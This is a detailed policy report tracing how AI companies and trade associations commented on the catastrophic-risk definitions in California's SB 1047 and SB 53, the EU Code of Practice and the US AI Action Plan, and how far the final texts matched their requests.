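# How AI Developers Lobbied on the Scope of Catastrophic Risk Rules, 2024–2026

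## Risk definitions and how companies comment on them

Since 2024, officials in California, Brussels and Washington have written laws, codes and plans about AI systems that could help cause a catastrophe, such as an engineered epidemic, an attack on a power grid or a model that escapes its developer's control. Any binding rule of this kind must define the risk it covers. The definition determines what a developer must test for and report, and in some versions what the state can sue it for. AI developers have therefore commented at length on the wording, sometimes under their own names and sometimes through trade associations.

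AI developers' requests are on record for four texts, including two California bills by State Senator Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against "critical harm". The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its much narrower successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk" and to report serious incidents to the state.

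The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, describes how companies can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, including those on "systemic risk". The Act uses this term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. Independent chairs appointed by the European Commission wrote the Code in several drafts, and signing it is voluntary. The US AI Action Plan, also from July 2025, is a White House policy document that does not bind developers. President Trump ordered it that January, partly to keep burdensome requirements away from private AI companies.

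### The parts of a definition

The category list, the most visible part of a risk definition, names the kinds of danger covered. These are typically chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, meaning a model that acts outside the control of its developer or user. The harm threshold sets how bad the result must be. In California's SB 53 (2025), the threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

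Legislators have tried several ways to define the causal link between a model and a harm. In an early version of SB 1047, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee described it, the harm had to be significantly harder to cause without the model. A late text of the bill, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered harms "caused or materially enabled" by a model. SB 53 requires only that the developer's work on the model will "materially contribute" to the harm. A model that supplied one useful component out of many has arguably contributed to an attack without enabling it. Only the earliest wording compares an attacker who has the model with one who has just a search engine. Policy people call that difference marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools already allow.

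SB 1047 and SB 53 both account for marginal risk by excluding harm from information that people could find elsewhere. Some definitions also count certain acts only when the model performs them with little or no human involvement. A definition may also include a catch-all clause for unnamed harms "of comparable severity" to the named ones. The late text of SB 1047 had such a clause, but SB 53 has none.

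Each part of a definition can determine whether an attack is covered. Suppose extortionists ask a large AI model for exact instructions for breaking into a regional power company's control system. They follow the instructions, fail to get their ransom, and burn out transformers worth $700 million. Nobody dies. Under the late text of SB 1047, this is a critical harm because the model gave precise instructions for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure and the damage exceeds $500 million. Under SB 53, the attack is out of scope because the damage is below the $1 billion threshold.

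A cyberattack that people run with an AI model falls outside SB 53 even if it causes $1.2 billion in damage, because the law counts a cyberattack only if the model carried it out with no meaningful human oversight. The same attack would be covered if the model conducted the whole intrusion by itself. For CBRN weapons, expert-level assistance from the model is enough, however closely people direct the work.

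If the target in the human-led version were a chain of department stores instead of a power company, the state's lawyers would have to rely on SB 1047's catch-all clause, because the bill's cyberattack category covers only critical infrastructure. And if the same instructions had been on a public website where an ordinary person could read them, the bill's exclusion would remove the attack from scope whatever the damage.

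### The list that developers already had

When Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, some developers already listed risk categories in their safety frameworks, which are published policies for testing models for dangerous abilities and responding to the results. In a letter about the bill, Anthropic (2024) named four frameworks: its own Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and the AGI Readiness Policy of Magic, a smaller company. It added that 16 companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such frameworks. Under these frameworks, a developer tests each new generation of models for the capability to cause catastrophic harm, and tightens its safety and security measures when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic sorted the dangers into large-scale misuse, such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and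 models that act autonomously in destructive ways.

In voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, leading companies promised to test for biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities and self-replication, as well as bias and discrimination. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) quotes other promises that went well beyond catastrophic risk, including reporting model capabilities publicly and supporting the training of students and workers.

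In SB 53's findings, the legislature wrote that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, and it named AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as the dangers of concern. This history makes lobbying harder to detect. If a law's risk categories resemble those in a company's framework, the company may have asked for them, but the drafters may equally have copied them from a public document or taken them from the same researchers as the company did.

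### How a company comments in each venue

A company commenting on a California bill writes to the chair of the committee that will hear it next, and may also send someone to testify. The letter's heading states the company's position, which can be support, opposition, "support if amended" or "oppose unless amended". The last two are in effect offers to bargain. Anthropic's letter of July 23, 2024, to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee took the "support if amended" position on SB 1047. The company said that it did not support the bill as written, but would if legislators made all the changes it listed. If they made only some, it might or might not support the bill. Its main demands concerned enforcement and a proposed new state agency. It listed its one request about the definition of critical harm under "minor changes", so that request may have mattered less to the company.

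Committee staff then collect the positions in a written analysis. For a hearing on September 11, 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed Anthropic as a supporter of SB 53 and the industry groups Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress as opponents. It listed three trade associations (the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet) as "oppose unless amended". Staff warned that some of these positions might be out of date because the latest amendments had been printed only the week before.

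In the EU, the Commission gathered written feedback on drafts of the Code through surveys, and the chairs held separate workshops with model providers. The process had no committee votes or labels recording each company's position. Companies could choose whether to publish their answers, so the public record of who asked for what is less complete than in Sacramento.

The US government used a public docket. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) invited anyone to submit up to 15 pages by March 15, 2025. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) reports that the White House had published 10,068 responses by late April. This is a far fuller record of what respondents asked for than the EU's. But the invitation listed "risks" among many possible topics without defining them, so there was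 no draft wording to amend. Respondents also had to agree that the government could reuse their words without attribution.

Trade associations write in all of these venues, but their letters are hard to use as evidence of what individual members want. In August 2025 the Business Software Alliance (2025) opposed SB 53, objecting among other things that "materially contribute" was too broad and might be impossible to determine. A footnote to the letter lists 40 members, including OpenAI, Microsoft, IBM and Cohere, but also Docusign, Zoom and Shopify, which have much less at stake in a law about the largest models. An outsider cannot tell from such a letter whether OpenAI pressed for the objection or merely did not oppose it, and members may not agree with one another. Carvão and his co-authors read 45 of the Action Plan responses closely, 16 of them from large technology companies, and concluded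 that the industry was far from united. Advocacy for safety was largely absent, with Anthropic the notable exception.

Still, the letters carry weight with officials. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed experts in early 2024 for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, and one called perceived industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence", because governments tend to defer to it. Two others thought that larger corporations may have more control over what an association decides. Associations and firms also seem to divide the work, with associations supplying the law and precedents and firms speaking from their own experience. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2,664 comments on 40 federal requests about AI and found that, in comments of equal length, associations cited legal sources at about 3.3 times the rate of businesses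 writing for themselves.

### What research on industry influence has found

The dominant term in this research is regulatory capture, which Wei and colleagues define as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. A company that persuades a committee to fix a clumsy definition has influenced policy, but this is not capture unless the outcome is against the public interest. The researchers stress that some industry participation is desirable because companies have expertise that governments lack.

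Researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence through academia in 10 and control over information in 9.

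Agenda-setting is the form of industry influence that bears most directly on risk definitions, because it includes steering officials toward some harms and away from others. One interviewee said that announcements such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the White House commitments essentially set the agenda for regulation. Another suggested that a large company may want the law to codify what it already does, because this costs it little and forces competitors to meet the same standard. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. Most also did not think that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

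*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identifies 27 mechanisms of capture. The researchers coded 100 news articles by hand and counted 249 instances of these mechanisms. The claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the most frequent justifications. They also write that the drafters of the EU Code weakened it at each stage until protections for human rights became optional. The count depends on what journalists chose to report, and the researchers say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

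Neither study traces a specific company request to a specific clause. The interviews could hardly have done so, since they took place before any of the four texts was finished. They also rest on a small, non-random sample and on what outsiders believe about dealings that mostly happen in private. Wei and colleagues also report that many companies that back regulation in public support it much less in private, so a published letter may understate what a company wanted.

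Larger datasets have not settled whether comments change rules. Tran and colleagues found that businesses cited less than every other kind of organization, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they overwhelm officials with technical evidence. The researchers could not test whether the comments had any effect, because many of the federal requests had not led to a rule. In the older research they review, some studies find that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, while others find only weak links between what commenters request and what agencies adopt. They also review Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that the binding text did not change in roughly two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, so an official who acknowledges a company's argument has not necessarily accepted it.

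### A test for influence

To judge whether a company's request influenced a rule, it helps to know what the company asked for, what the text contained before and after the request, who else asked for the same thing, and any reason the drafters gave for the change. The case for influence is strongest when one company proposed distinctive wording, the wording then appeared in the text, and an official explained why. The case is much weaker when universities or open-source groups had made the same complaint.

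Stated reasons are rare and often vague. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was unusually frank when it wrote that legislators had narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns" and listed the changes, but it did not say which organizations had wanted which changes. Other records omit names altogether. Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert study, after his veto, and SB 53 was meant to put it into practice. The draft report drew more than 60 submissions, at least a quarter of them from industry. The report summarizes this feedback without attributing it to anyone.

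The deadline for reporting safety incidents is not part of the risk definition, but it shows how the test works. SB 1047 gave developers 72 hours. In July 2024, Anthropic asked for 15 days, arguing that a shorter deadline would distract the people dealing with the incident. SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Anthropic got the 15 days it asked for, but it is less clear whether it got them because it asked. A veto, an expert report and a new bill came in between, and the committee's list of concessions does not mention the deadline. The Business Software Alliance complained in August 2025 that even 15 days was unreasonable, but the drafters did not change it.

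## SB 1047: objections to the first definitions, February to July 2024

When Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024, the bill's central term was "hazardous capability". Under the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a model had a hazardous capability if people could use it to enable any of the following harms, and if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a model covered by the bill:

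- the creation or use of a CBRN weapon in a way that results in mass casualties
- at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones
- at least $500 million of damage by a model that autonomously does something that would violate the Penal Code if a human did it
- other threats to public safety and security "of comparable severity"

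The definitions set no number for mass casualties and counted deaths only in the item on weapons. An attack on a power grid that killed hundreds of people but did only $200 million of damage would have been covered, if at all, by the catch-all clause. The bill already used the term "critical harm", but only as a name for the harms on this list.

Another clause widened the definition to include capabilities that would appear only after "third-party experts" had fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new data) or otherwise modified it to demonstrate them. The bill's broader term, "posttraining modification", also covered giving the model tools and removing its safeguards. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, so a test of the finished product may find nothing alarming. But someone who downloads or steals the model can often train the refusals away, so the clause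 made developers consider what the model could do without them.

The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or expected to perform similarly to such models. Before training one, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This meant reasonably ruling out that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one, with a margin for safety and an allowance for later modifications. A developer that could make the determination certified it under penalty of perjury and avoided most of the bill's other duties. Otherwise, it could train the model only with strong security, a way to shut the model down and a written safety protocol, and only if no unreasonable risk remained.

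In April, Wiener replaced the determination with an optional "limited duty exemption", as the marked-up bill text in *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) shows. The test stayed almost the same, so the fine-tuning clause still affected how hard the exemption was to get.

### What the industry letters objected to

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) led the main opposition. Eight business groups signed its letter of March 26, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which published it (CCIA (2024)). Ten signed the letter of May 8, which the Software and Information Industry Association published (SIIA (2024)). Some signatories, such as TechNet, lobby for technology companies, while others represent advertisers, manufacturers and land title companies.

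Neither letter asked legislators to strike a category or raise a harm threshold. The coalition mentioned CBRN weapons and threats of "comparable severity" only in passing, as examples of what the definition covered. It objected that the fine-tuning clause made the definition too broad, and that the definition left unclear what counted as "close" to a hazardous capability and what margin for safety was reasonable. It wanted California to wait for federal bodies to finish their work on testing, and did not propose alternative wording.

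Most of both letters concerned other matters. The coalition argued that liability should rest with the user who intends harm, because a developer cannot foresee or block every misuse. It said the shutdown and incident-reporting duties were incompatible with open-source release, because the developer cannot track a model once others have downloaded it. It also argued that a compute threshold was a poor measure of risk, since a small model can be more dangerous than a large one. That argument would support extending the bill to small models, which the coalition did not request. Finally, it argued that the whole subject should be left to the federal government.

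Chamber of Progress, a tech trade association, is the only group recorded as disputing the dangers themselves. Writing separately on March 11, it told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill forced developers into "speculative fiction" about machines run amok, with no basis in reality (Chamber of Progress, 2024). Its criticism was aimed at loss of control, the subject of the bill's third item. It did not mention biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure, which are harder to dismiss as fiction. It too quoted the fine-tuning clause, and said that the clause alone could halt the development of covered models. Its other objections were about competition and liability for what third parties do. It expected the bill to entrench the largest developers by treating models derived from existing ones more lightly than new ones.

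Meta objected under its own name in June. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote in a five-page letter to Wiener that the company shared the goal of safe development but that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Sherman wrote that no benchmarks existed for the kind of safety testing the bill called for. This objection bears indirectly on the definition, because a developer can accept that a model able to help build a biological weapon is dangerous and still have no agreed way to show that its own model lacks that ability. Sherman's other main objection was to "unrealistic obligations" on open-source providers. Meta had a stake in that point, since it releases its Llama models for anyone to download.

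*Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (The Markup, 2024) quotes Google as saying that the bill would make California one of the world's least favorable places to develop and deploy AI. This is an economic objection to having the law at all, or at least to having it in one state, and it would apply whatever dangers the bill listed.

The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta, IBM and many startups, concentrated on open source. Its open letter, described in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024), argued that companies have little or no control over a model after someone downloads it, yet the bill would hold them partly responsible for whatever people made from it. In a later statement, the Alliance dated its first public objections to May 2024. It again led with the burden on open-source development and did not contest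 the category list there either.

### The claim about jailbreaking

In both letters, the coalition paraphrased the fine-tuning clause as covering models whose dangerous capabilities emerge "if third parties essentially jailbreak the model". People have found ways to jailbreak nearly every model, so a reader could easily conclude that the definition covered nearly all of them.

The paraphrase was partly fair. A jailbreak is usually a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training, whereas the clause concerned changes to the model itself. But those changes included removing safeguards, so a developer could not pass the test merely because its model refused to help. This mattered greatly to open-source developers, who cannot monitor users or withdraw access after release and have few safeguards other than the model's refusals.

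However, a successful jailbreak did not by itself bring a model under the definition. Without its safeguards, the model still had to be able to enable one of the listed harms, and the harm had to be significantly harder to cause without a covered model. A jailbroken model that only recited bomb-making instructions anyone could find with a search engine would not have a hazardous capability. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reads the bill the same way, describing its intended targets as models that could cause massive harm if they lacked sufficient safeguards. The definition determined which precautions the developer had to take. It did not ban the models it covered, although a release could still be off limits if an unreasonable risk remained.

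The better objection, which the coalition did not spell out, was that the clause set no limit on the amount of fine-tuning. Experts fine-tuning a model might reveal an ability it already had, or they might add one by training it on specialized data. The words "intending to demonstrate those abilities" suggest that the drafters meant the former, but a developer certifying under penalty of perjury would want explicit wording.

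In its analysis for a June 18 hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) considered a rule that would leave the original developer responsible for a model until someone else had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power needed for the smallest covered model. Committee staff doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety across that much fine-tuning. According to OpenAI, a model's behavior begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which staff estimated at 200,000 tokens, or pieces of text. That is about one part in 65 million of GPT-4's training data, which leaked and possibly unreliable figures put at 13 trillion tokens.

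### Wiener's replies

On May 20, a few days after the coalition's second letter was due before the Senate Appropriations Committee, Wiener answered the critics in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (Wiener, 2024). He denied that the bill banned any model, required a license or threatened developers with prison for their work. The only criminal penalty was for perjury. Developers had to take reasonable steps to reduce the risk of catastrophe, but did not have to eliminate it.

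Wiener said the bill was about marginal risk, such as help with designing a novel biological weapon, but conceded that this was hard to put into legal language and asked for suggestions. The letter also described the covered risks as "concrete and specific", naming weapons that cause mass casualties and large losses from cybercrime or attacks on infrastructure. That summary left out the two items most open to dispute, autonomous crime by a model and the catch-all clause.

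Wiener replied to the complaint about liability that California law already lets people sue a developer whose carelessness causes harm, whatever the size of the model. He said the bill would make the standard clearer and that only the attorney general could enforce the bill. He had rejected proposals for automatic liability, licensing and lawsuits by members of the public. On open source, he said the shutdown duty applied only while the developer still possessed the model. He was also considering changes to the definitions of covered and derivative models after meeting people from the open-source community, startups and universities.

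In June, Wiener replied to Meta that the bill did not cover startups or ban open-sourcing, and added that some in the tech sector oppose any AI regulation "no matter how limited or narrow". By then the loudest opponents were investors. Y Combinator, a startup incubator, had circulated a letter, signed by more than 130 startup founders, claiming that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. On July 1 Wiener wrote to Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). He told Fortune (2024) that he "did not appreciate how toxic the division is".

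### From "hazardous capability" to "critical harm"

When the California Senate Judiciary Committee considered the bill on April 2, the category list was the same in substance as in February. The Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May. The larger changes came in the June 5 version and in the amendments that the Assembly privacy committee proposed for its June 18 hearing.

| Part of the definition | February 7 | June 5 | June 18 amendments |
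|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Mass casualties | Same | Same |
| Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | $500 million of damage | Same | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage |
| Autonomous crime by a model | $500 million of damage; any violation of the Penal Code | $500 million of damage; the crime must cause bodily harm, theft or harm to property | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage; only serious or violent felonies |
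| Catch-all clause | "Other threats" of comparable severity | "Other grave threats" | "Other grave harms" |
| Marginal risk | Harm significantly harder to cause without a covered model | Nearly the same | Excludes only harm from publicly accessible information |
| Abilities that appear after expert fine-tuning | Counted | Counted | Clause deleted |

By June 5 the test for the exemption had also become less strict. The marked-up text on the bill-tracking site LegiPlex shows that a developer now had to "provide reasonable assurance" that there was no hazardous capability, rather than "reasonably exclude the possibility" of one. The bill stated that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty.

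The June 18 amendments dropped "hazardous capability" and made "critical harm" the central term. The committee explained that the bill had alternated confusingly between the two terms, whose definitions relied on each other. The test became whether a model posed an unreasonable risk of "causing or enabling" a listed harm. The change made the bill easier to read, but developers still had to assess the risks of later modifications and remained responsible for copies that others had fine-tuned below the 3 × 10^25 threshold.

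The committee also rewrote the marginal risk test, which expanded the bill's scope. Staff gave the example of an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree. The old wording might not have covered this, because the robot's maker could just as easily have stabbed people without the robot. Wiener and the bill's sponsors said they had meant to exclude only information that people could find elsewhere, so the committee limited the exclusion to that. It admitted that the new wording was imperfect, partly because the public information might itself have come from another advanced model.

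The autonomous crime item became narrower in one respect. A model that stole $600 million by fraud would have met the June 5 test, because theft was enough. Ordinary fraud is not a serious or violent felony in California, so under the new wording the state would have had to rely on the catch-all clause to cover the same conduct.

### Whose requests the changes matched

None of the largest AI developers appeared by name in the committee's list of supporters and opponents for June 18. The registered opponents were mostly trade associations. The June amendments were therefore probably not a response to the letters from Meta or Google, although Meta had already expressed its views through the AI Alliance.

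An industry argument most clearly changed the bill in the case of the limited duty exemption, but the change worked out badly for the industry. In March the coalition complained that a developer had to rule out dangerous capabilities before training but could not discover them without training. It concluded that the bill would prevent developers from training frontier models at all. That was wrong, because the bill set out what a developer without a determination had to do before, during and after training. In May the coalition dismissed the new exemption as "a distinction without a difference". This criticism had some merit, and *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, an online commentary on the bill, also found that the exemption mostly mirrored the earlier mechanism.

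CalChamber then repeated the catch-22 argument to the Assembly. The committee quoted it at length, agreed that the position was impossible, and removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model would have to take the full set of precautions. The committee also reasoned that if models above the threshold are inherently risky, it makes little sense to exempt some of them. *Thoughts on SB 1047* argued that the change raised costs without improving safety.

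The deletion of the fine-tuning clause was the change in the June text closest to what the trade associations wanted. Both the coalition and Chamber of Progress had quoted and attacked the clause. But the committee presented the rewrite as a simplification and did not credit the associations, and most of the underlying duty remained.

Other changes matched requests from open-source groups at least as well as those from large developers. The February bill had also covered models below the compute threshold if they performed like models above it, a test the coalition had called unclear. Wiener still included this test when he described the bill on May 20, but the version in place by June 5 dropped it and required a covered model to have cost more than $100 million in computing power. Under that version, a model no longer counted as a derivative of the original once someone had fine-tuned it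 with more than 25 percent of the original computing power. Openly licensed copies were also excluded from the shutdown duty. Wiener had promised changes on fine-tuning and shutdown to calm open-source critics, who included the AI Alliance and academics such as Fei-Fei Li of Stanford. CalChamber called the amendments "important steps in responding to the open-source community" but continued to oppose the bill.

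The change to "reasonable assurance" cannot be attributed to a single objector either. The coalition had said that the certainty required was impracticable if not impossible, but so had many others. In June, a coalition letter from outside the large developers still claimed that developers would have to "guarantee" that no one could misuse their models (International Center for Law & Economics, 2024). Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* lists this claim among the common misreadings, and notes that Wiener's side amended the bill partly to accommodate opposition based on such misreadings.

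No known industry letter asked for the narrower autonomous crime item, and the committee did not explain it. Adding mass casualties to two of the categories, weakening the marginal risk exclusion, and requiring outside audits from 2028 all went against the industry's interests. Wiener agreed to keep working with the committee on the exclusion for public information and on aligning the bill's terms with industry standards, so parts of the definition were still open to change when Anthropic sent its own list of amendments in July.

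## SB 1047: company amendments and the final text, July to September 2024

In the spring, companies and trade associations attacked SB 1047 without proposing a different definition of the harms it covered. Anthropic is the first developer known to have proposed one, in its July 23 letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Wiener amended the bill in August. CalMatters (2024) reported that the Assembly passed it 48–15 on August 28 and the Senate agreed to the amended version the next morning. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

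### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic accepted that a law could properly address catastrophic risk, whether from misuse or from a model's own actions. It wrote that most current models could not yet cause such harm but that future ones probably could before long, and that companies lacked enough incentive to manage the danger on their own. It described a catastrophic event using the bill's threshold of mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

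Anthropic mainly wanted to change when the state could act. Under the July version, the state could seek large penalties from a developer whose safety protocol was inadequate, even if the model had harmed nobody. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew well enough what an adequate protocol looked like. Its leaders had spent months drafting the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, and they still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. Anthropic also argued that a new state agency that had never built a frontier model might get the requirements wrong.

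Anthropic proposed that developers of models costing more than $100 million to train should have to write and publish a protocol, but could decide what to put in it. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a developer had no protocol, failed to follow it or lied about it, or if there was an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, the developer would share liability if its protocol had fallen short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to the harm, even if someone else had carried out the attack. Anthropic argued that a developer can train a model to refuse to help a terrorist, whereas a laptop maker has no realistic way to stop a terrorist from using its product.

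When the state reviews protocols in advance, the definition of critical harm determines what developers test for. Under this plan, developers would pay only after a catastrophe, and a court would also have to decide whether the event met the definition. A vaguely defined category of harm could therefore become very expensive.

Anthropic asked for two changes to the definition. The first would exclude military and intelligence operations that served US national security objectives, so that a developer would not be liable for the government's authorized use of force. Anthropic granted that such uses of AI were open to debate, but thought the debate belonged at the federal level. The second would delete the catch-all clause, which Anthropic called vague.

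The catch-all clause was vague about which other harms it covered, but it required them to be as grave as the named ones. If a model helped a group plan the bombing of a full stadium with ordinary explosives, hundreds of people might die, but the attack would involve no CBRN weapon, no cyberattack and no independent action by the model. Only the catch-all clause would cover such an attack, which would fit Anthropic's own description of a catastrophe.

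### The definition in the enrolled bill

Legislators granted neither request in the enrolled bill, the version that both houses passed and sent to the governor. The table compares the definition in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) with the June amendments and Anthropic's letter.

| Part of the definition | June 18 amendments | Anthropic's request | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|---|
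| CBRN weapons | Mass casualties | None | Same |
| Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | None | Same threshold; the model must conduct the attack or give precise instructions for it |
| Conduct by the model itself | Autonomous conduct equivalent to a serious or violent felony; same threshold | None | Conduct with limited human oversight, equivalent to a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence; same threshold |
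| Catch-all clause | Other grave harms of comparable severity | Delete | Kept |
| US military and intelligence operations | No exclusion | Exclude | No exclusion |
| Link between model and harm | "Causing or enabling" | None | "Caused or materially enabled" |
| Public information | Excludes harm from publicly accessible information | None | Excludes it only if an ordinary person could reasonably access the information |

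The closest thing to a military exclusion in the enrolled bill was a clause about federal contracts. It released a developer from the bill's safety duties for a product or service only where those duties would strictly conflict with the terms of a contract with a federal government body. Military use alone did not trigger the clause, and the bill still covered the same model in every other use. It is unclear whether Anthropic secured the clause, because the list of August amendments that one of the bill's sponsors published does not mention it. A year later, legislators came much closer to what Anthropic had wanted when they excluded lawful federal activity from SB 53, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded.

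The missing exclusion may have mattered less than Anthropic feared. The bill defined critical infrastructure by the effect its loss would have in California, so a US cyberattack on a foreign power grid would rarely have counted. A missile strike directed by a model with little human oversight would have counted under the third item only if it would be a crime for a human to do the same, which a lawful military strike generally is not. The catch-all clause was the main remaining risk for a military supplier, so deleting it would probably also have solved much of the military problem.

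### The changes Anthropic did not request

The drafters had probably rewritten the items on cyberattacks and on the model's own conduct before Anthropic sent its letter. *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, a summary by the security professionals' association ASIS International, seems to describe the July version because it still says "cause or enable" without "materially", but it already includes the wording on precise instructions and limited human oversight. The Assembly Judiciary Committee passed the bill on July 2, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), and a new version appeared the next day. Wiener had promised the privacy committee in June that he would refine the bill's terms, which explains the rewrite at least as well as lobbying does.

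The cyberattack item became narrower. The June wording did not specify what the model had to do, so a model that wrote convincing emails to a utility's staff might have counted as enabling an attack on the utility. The enrolled bill required the model to conduct the attack or supply precise instructions for it, so general help with research or drafting would probably no longer have been enough.

The item on the model's own conduct became broader. The test changed from acting "autonomously" to the looser "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and the crimes covered expanded from serious or violent felonies to most crimes that require some degree of fault. The conduct also had to cause death, great bodily injury, or property damage or loss, but property loss includes stolen money, so the definition again covered large-scale fraud by a model, which the June amendments had left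 to the catch-all clause.

In August, the drafters changed "enabled" to "materially enabled". Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained why in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. If someone makes a safe model dangerous but could just as easily have built a dangerous one from scratch, he argued, the original developer should not be responsible, because its model made no difference. The amendment partly restored the marginal risk test that the privacy committee had cut back in June. Anthropic had not asked for the change, but of the changes to the definition, it came closest to an industry demand, because trade associations had complained since March about liability for what third parties did with a model.

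The August change narrowed the exclusion for public information, to developers' disadvantage. Calvin gave the example of a model that synthesizes obscure virology papers expertly enough for someone to make and release a bioweapon. The June wording might have excluded the resulting harm because each paper was public, but the August wording did not exclude it, because an ordinary person could not have got that synthesis elsewhere.

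The definition did not change again after this. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024) shows the August 22 and enrolled versions side by side, and their wording on critical harm is identical. Companies that wrote later could still influence the votes and the governor, but it was too late to change the text.

### What Anthropic obtained on enforcement

Anthropic did much better on its main concern. Except for offenses against whistleblowers, the enrolled bill allowed the state to fine a developer only for a violation that caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The maximum fine was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximums would be $10 million and $30 million.

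The enrolled bill still differed somewhat from the system Anthropic had proposed. Anthropic wanted developers to be liable for catastrophes, but under the bill a violation that injured one person or damaged some property could lead to a fine. The attorney general could also seek an injunction before anyone had been hurt. Calvin answered that under existing California law, courts grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury.

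The drafters dropped the planned Frontier Model Division, as Anthropic had asked, but gave some of its powers to an existing state agency. They removed the penalty of perjury and the rules on uniform pricing. Anthropic had also suggested that anyone who fine-tuned another developer's model should take on a developer's duties only after spending $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was higher. The drafters adopted the $10 million figure without the percentage. They kept the requirement that cloud providers check the identity of large customers, which Anthropic had said duplicated federal rules.

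The best evidence that Anthropic influenced the bill is a provision on "reasonable care", the standard that replaced "reasonable assurance" in August. Anthropic had asked legislators to make the quality of a developer's protocol a factor in judging whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The enrolled bill lists that quality first among four factors. The request was unusually specific, no other organization is known to have made it, and it entered the text within weeks. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* also credited the company with some of the changes.

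Anthropic was one of several companies that influenced other changes. On August 2, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) complained to Wiener about the perjury provision and courts' power to order a developer to delete a model. The August amendments dropped both. Calvin attributed the removal of uniform pricing to feedback from startups as well as larger companies.

On August 8, the Firefox developer Mozilla, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face (2024) objected that "reasonable assurance" was open-ended. They compared the bill to holding the developer of a word processor responsible for a ransom note written with it. They also wanted a broader definition of open-source models and clearer limits on the state's power to change which models the bill covered. They did not ask to change the list of harms.

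On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill now seemed "halfway" between Anthropic's proposed version and the original. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that the benefits likely outweighed the costs, although the company was not certain. The letter discussed the remaining problems, including the audit rules, injunctions, the short deadline for reporting incidents and the breadth of the whistleblower protections. It did not mention the catch-all clause or military operations.

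"Halfway" is a fair description of the bill as a whole, but Anthropic got neither of the changes it requested to the definition of critical harm. Apparently it did not consider either important enough to raise again.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI also develops large models, cautiously supported the bill too, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). There is no known statement by xAI itself about the definition.

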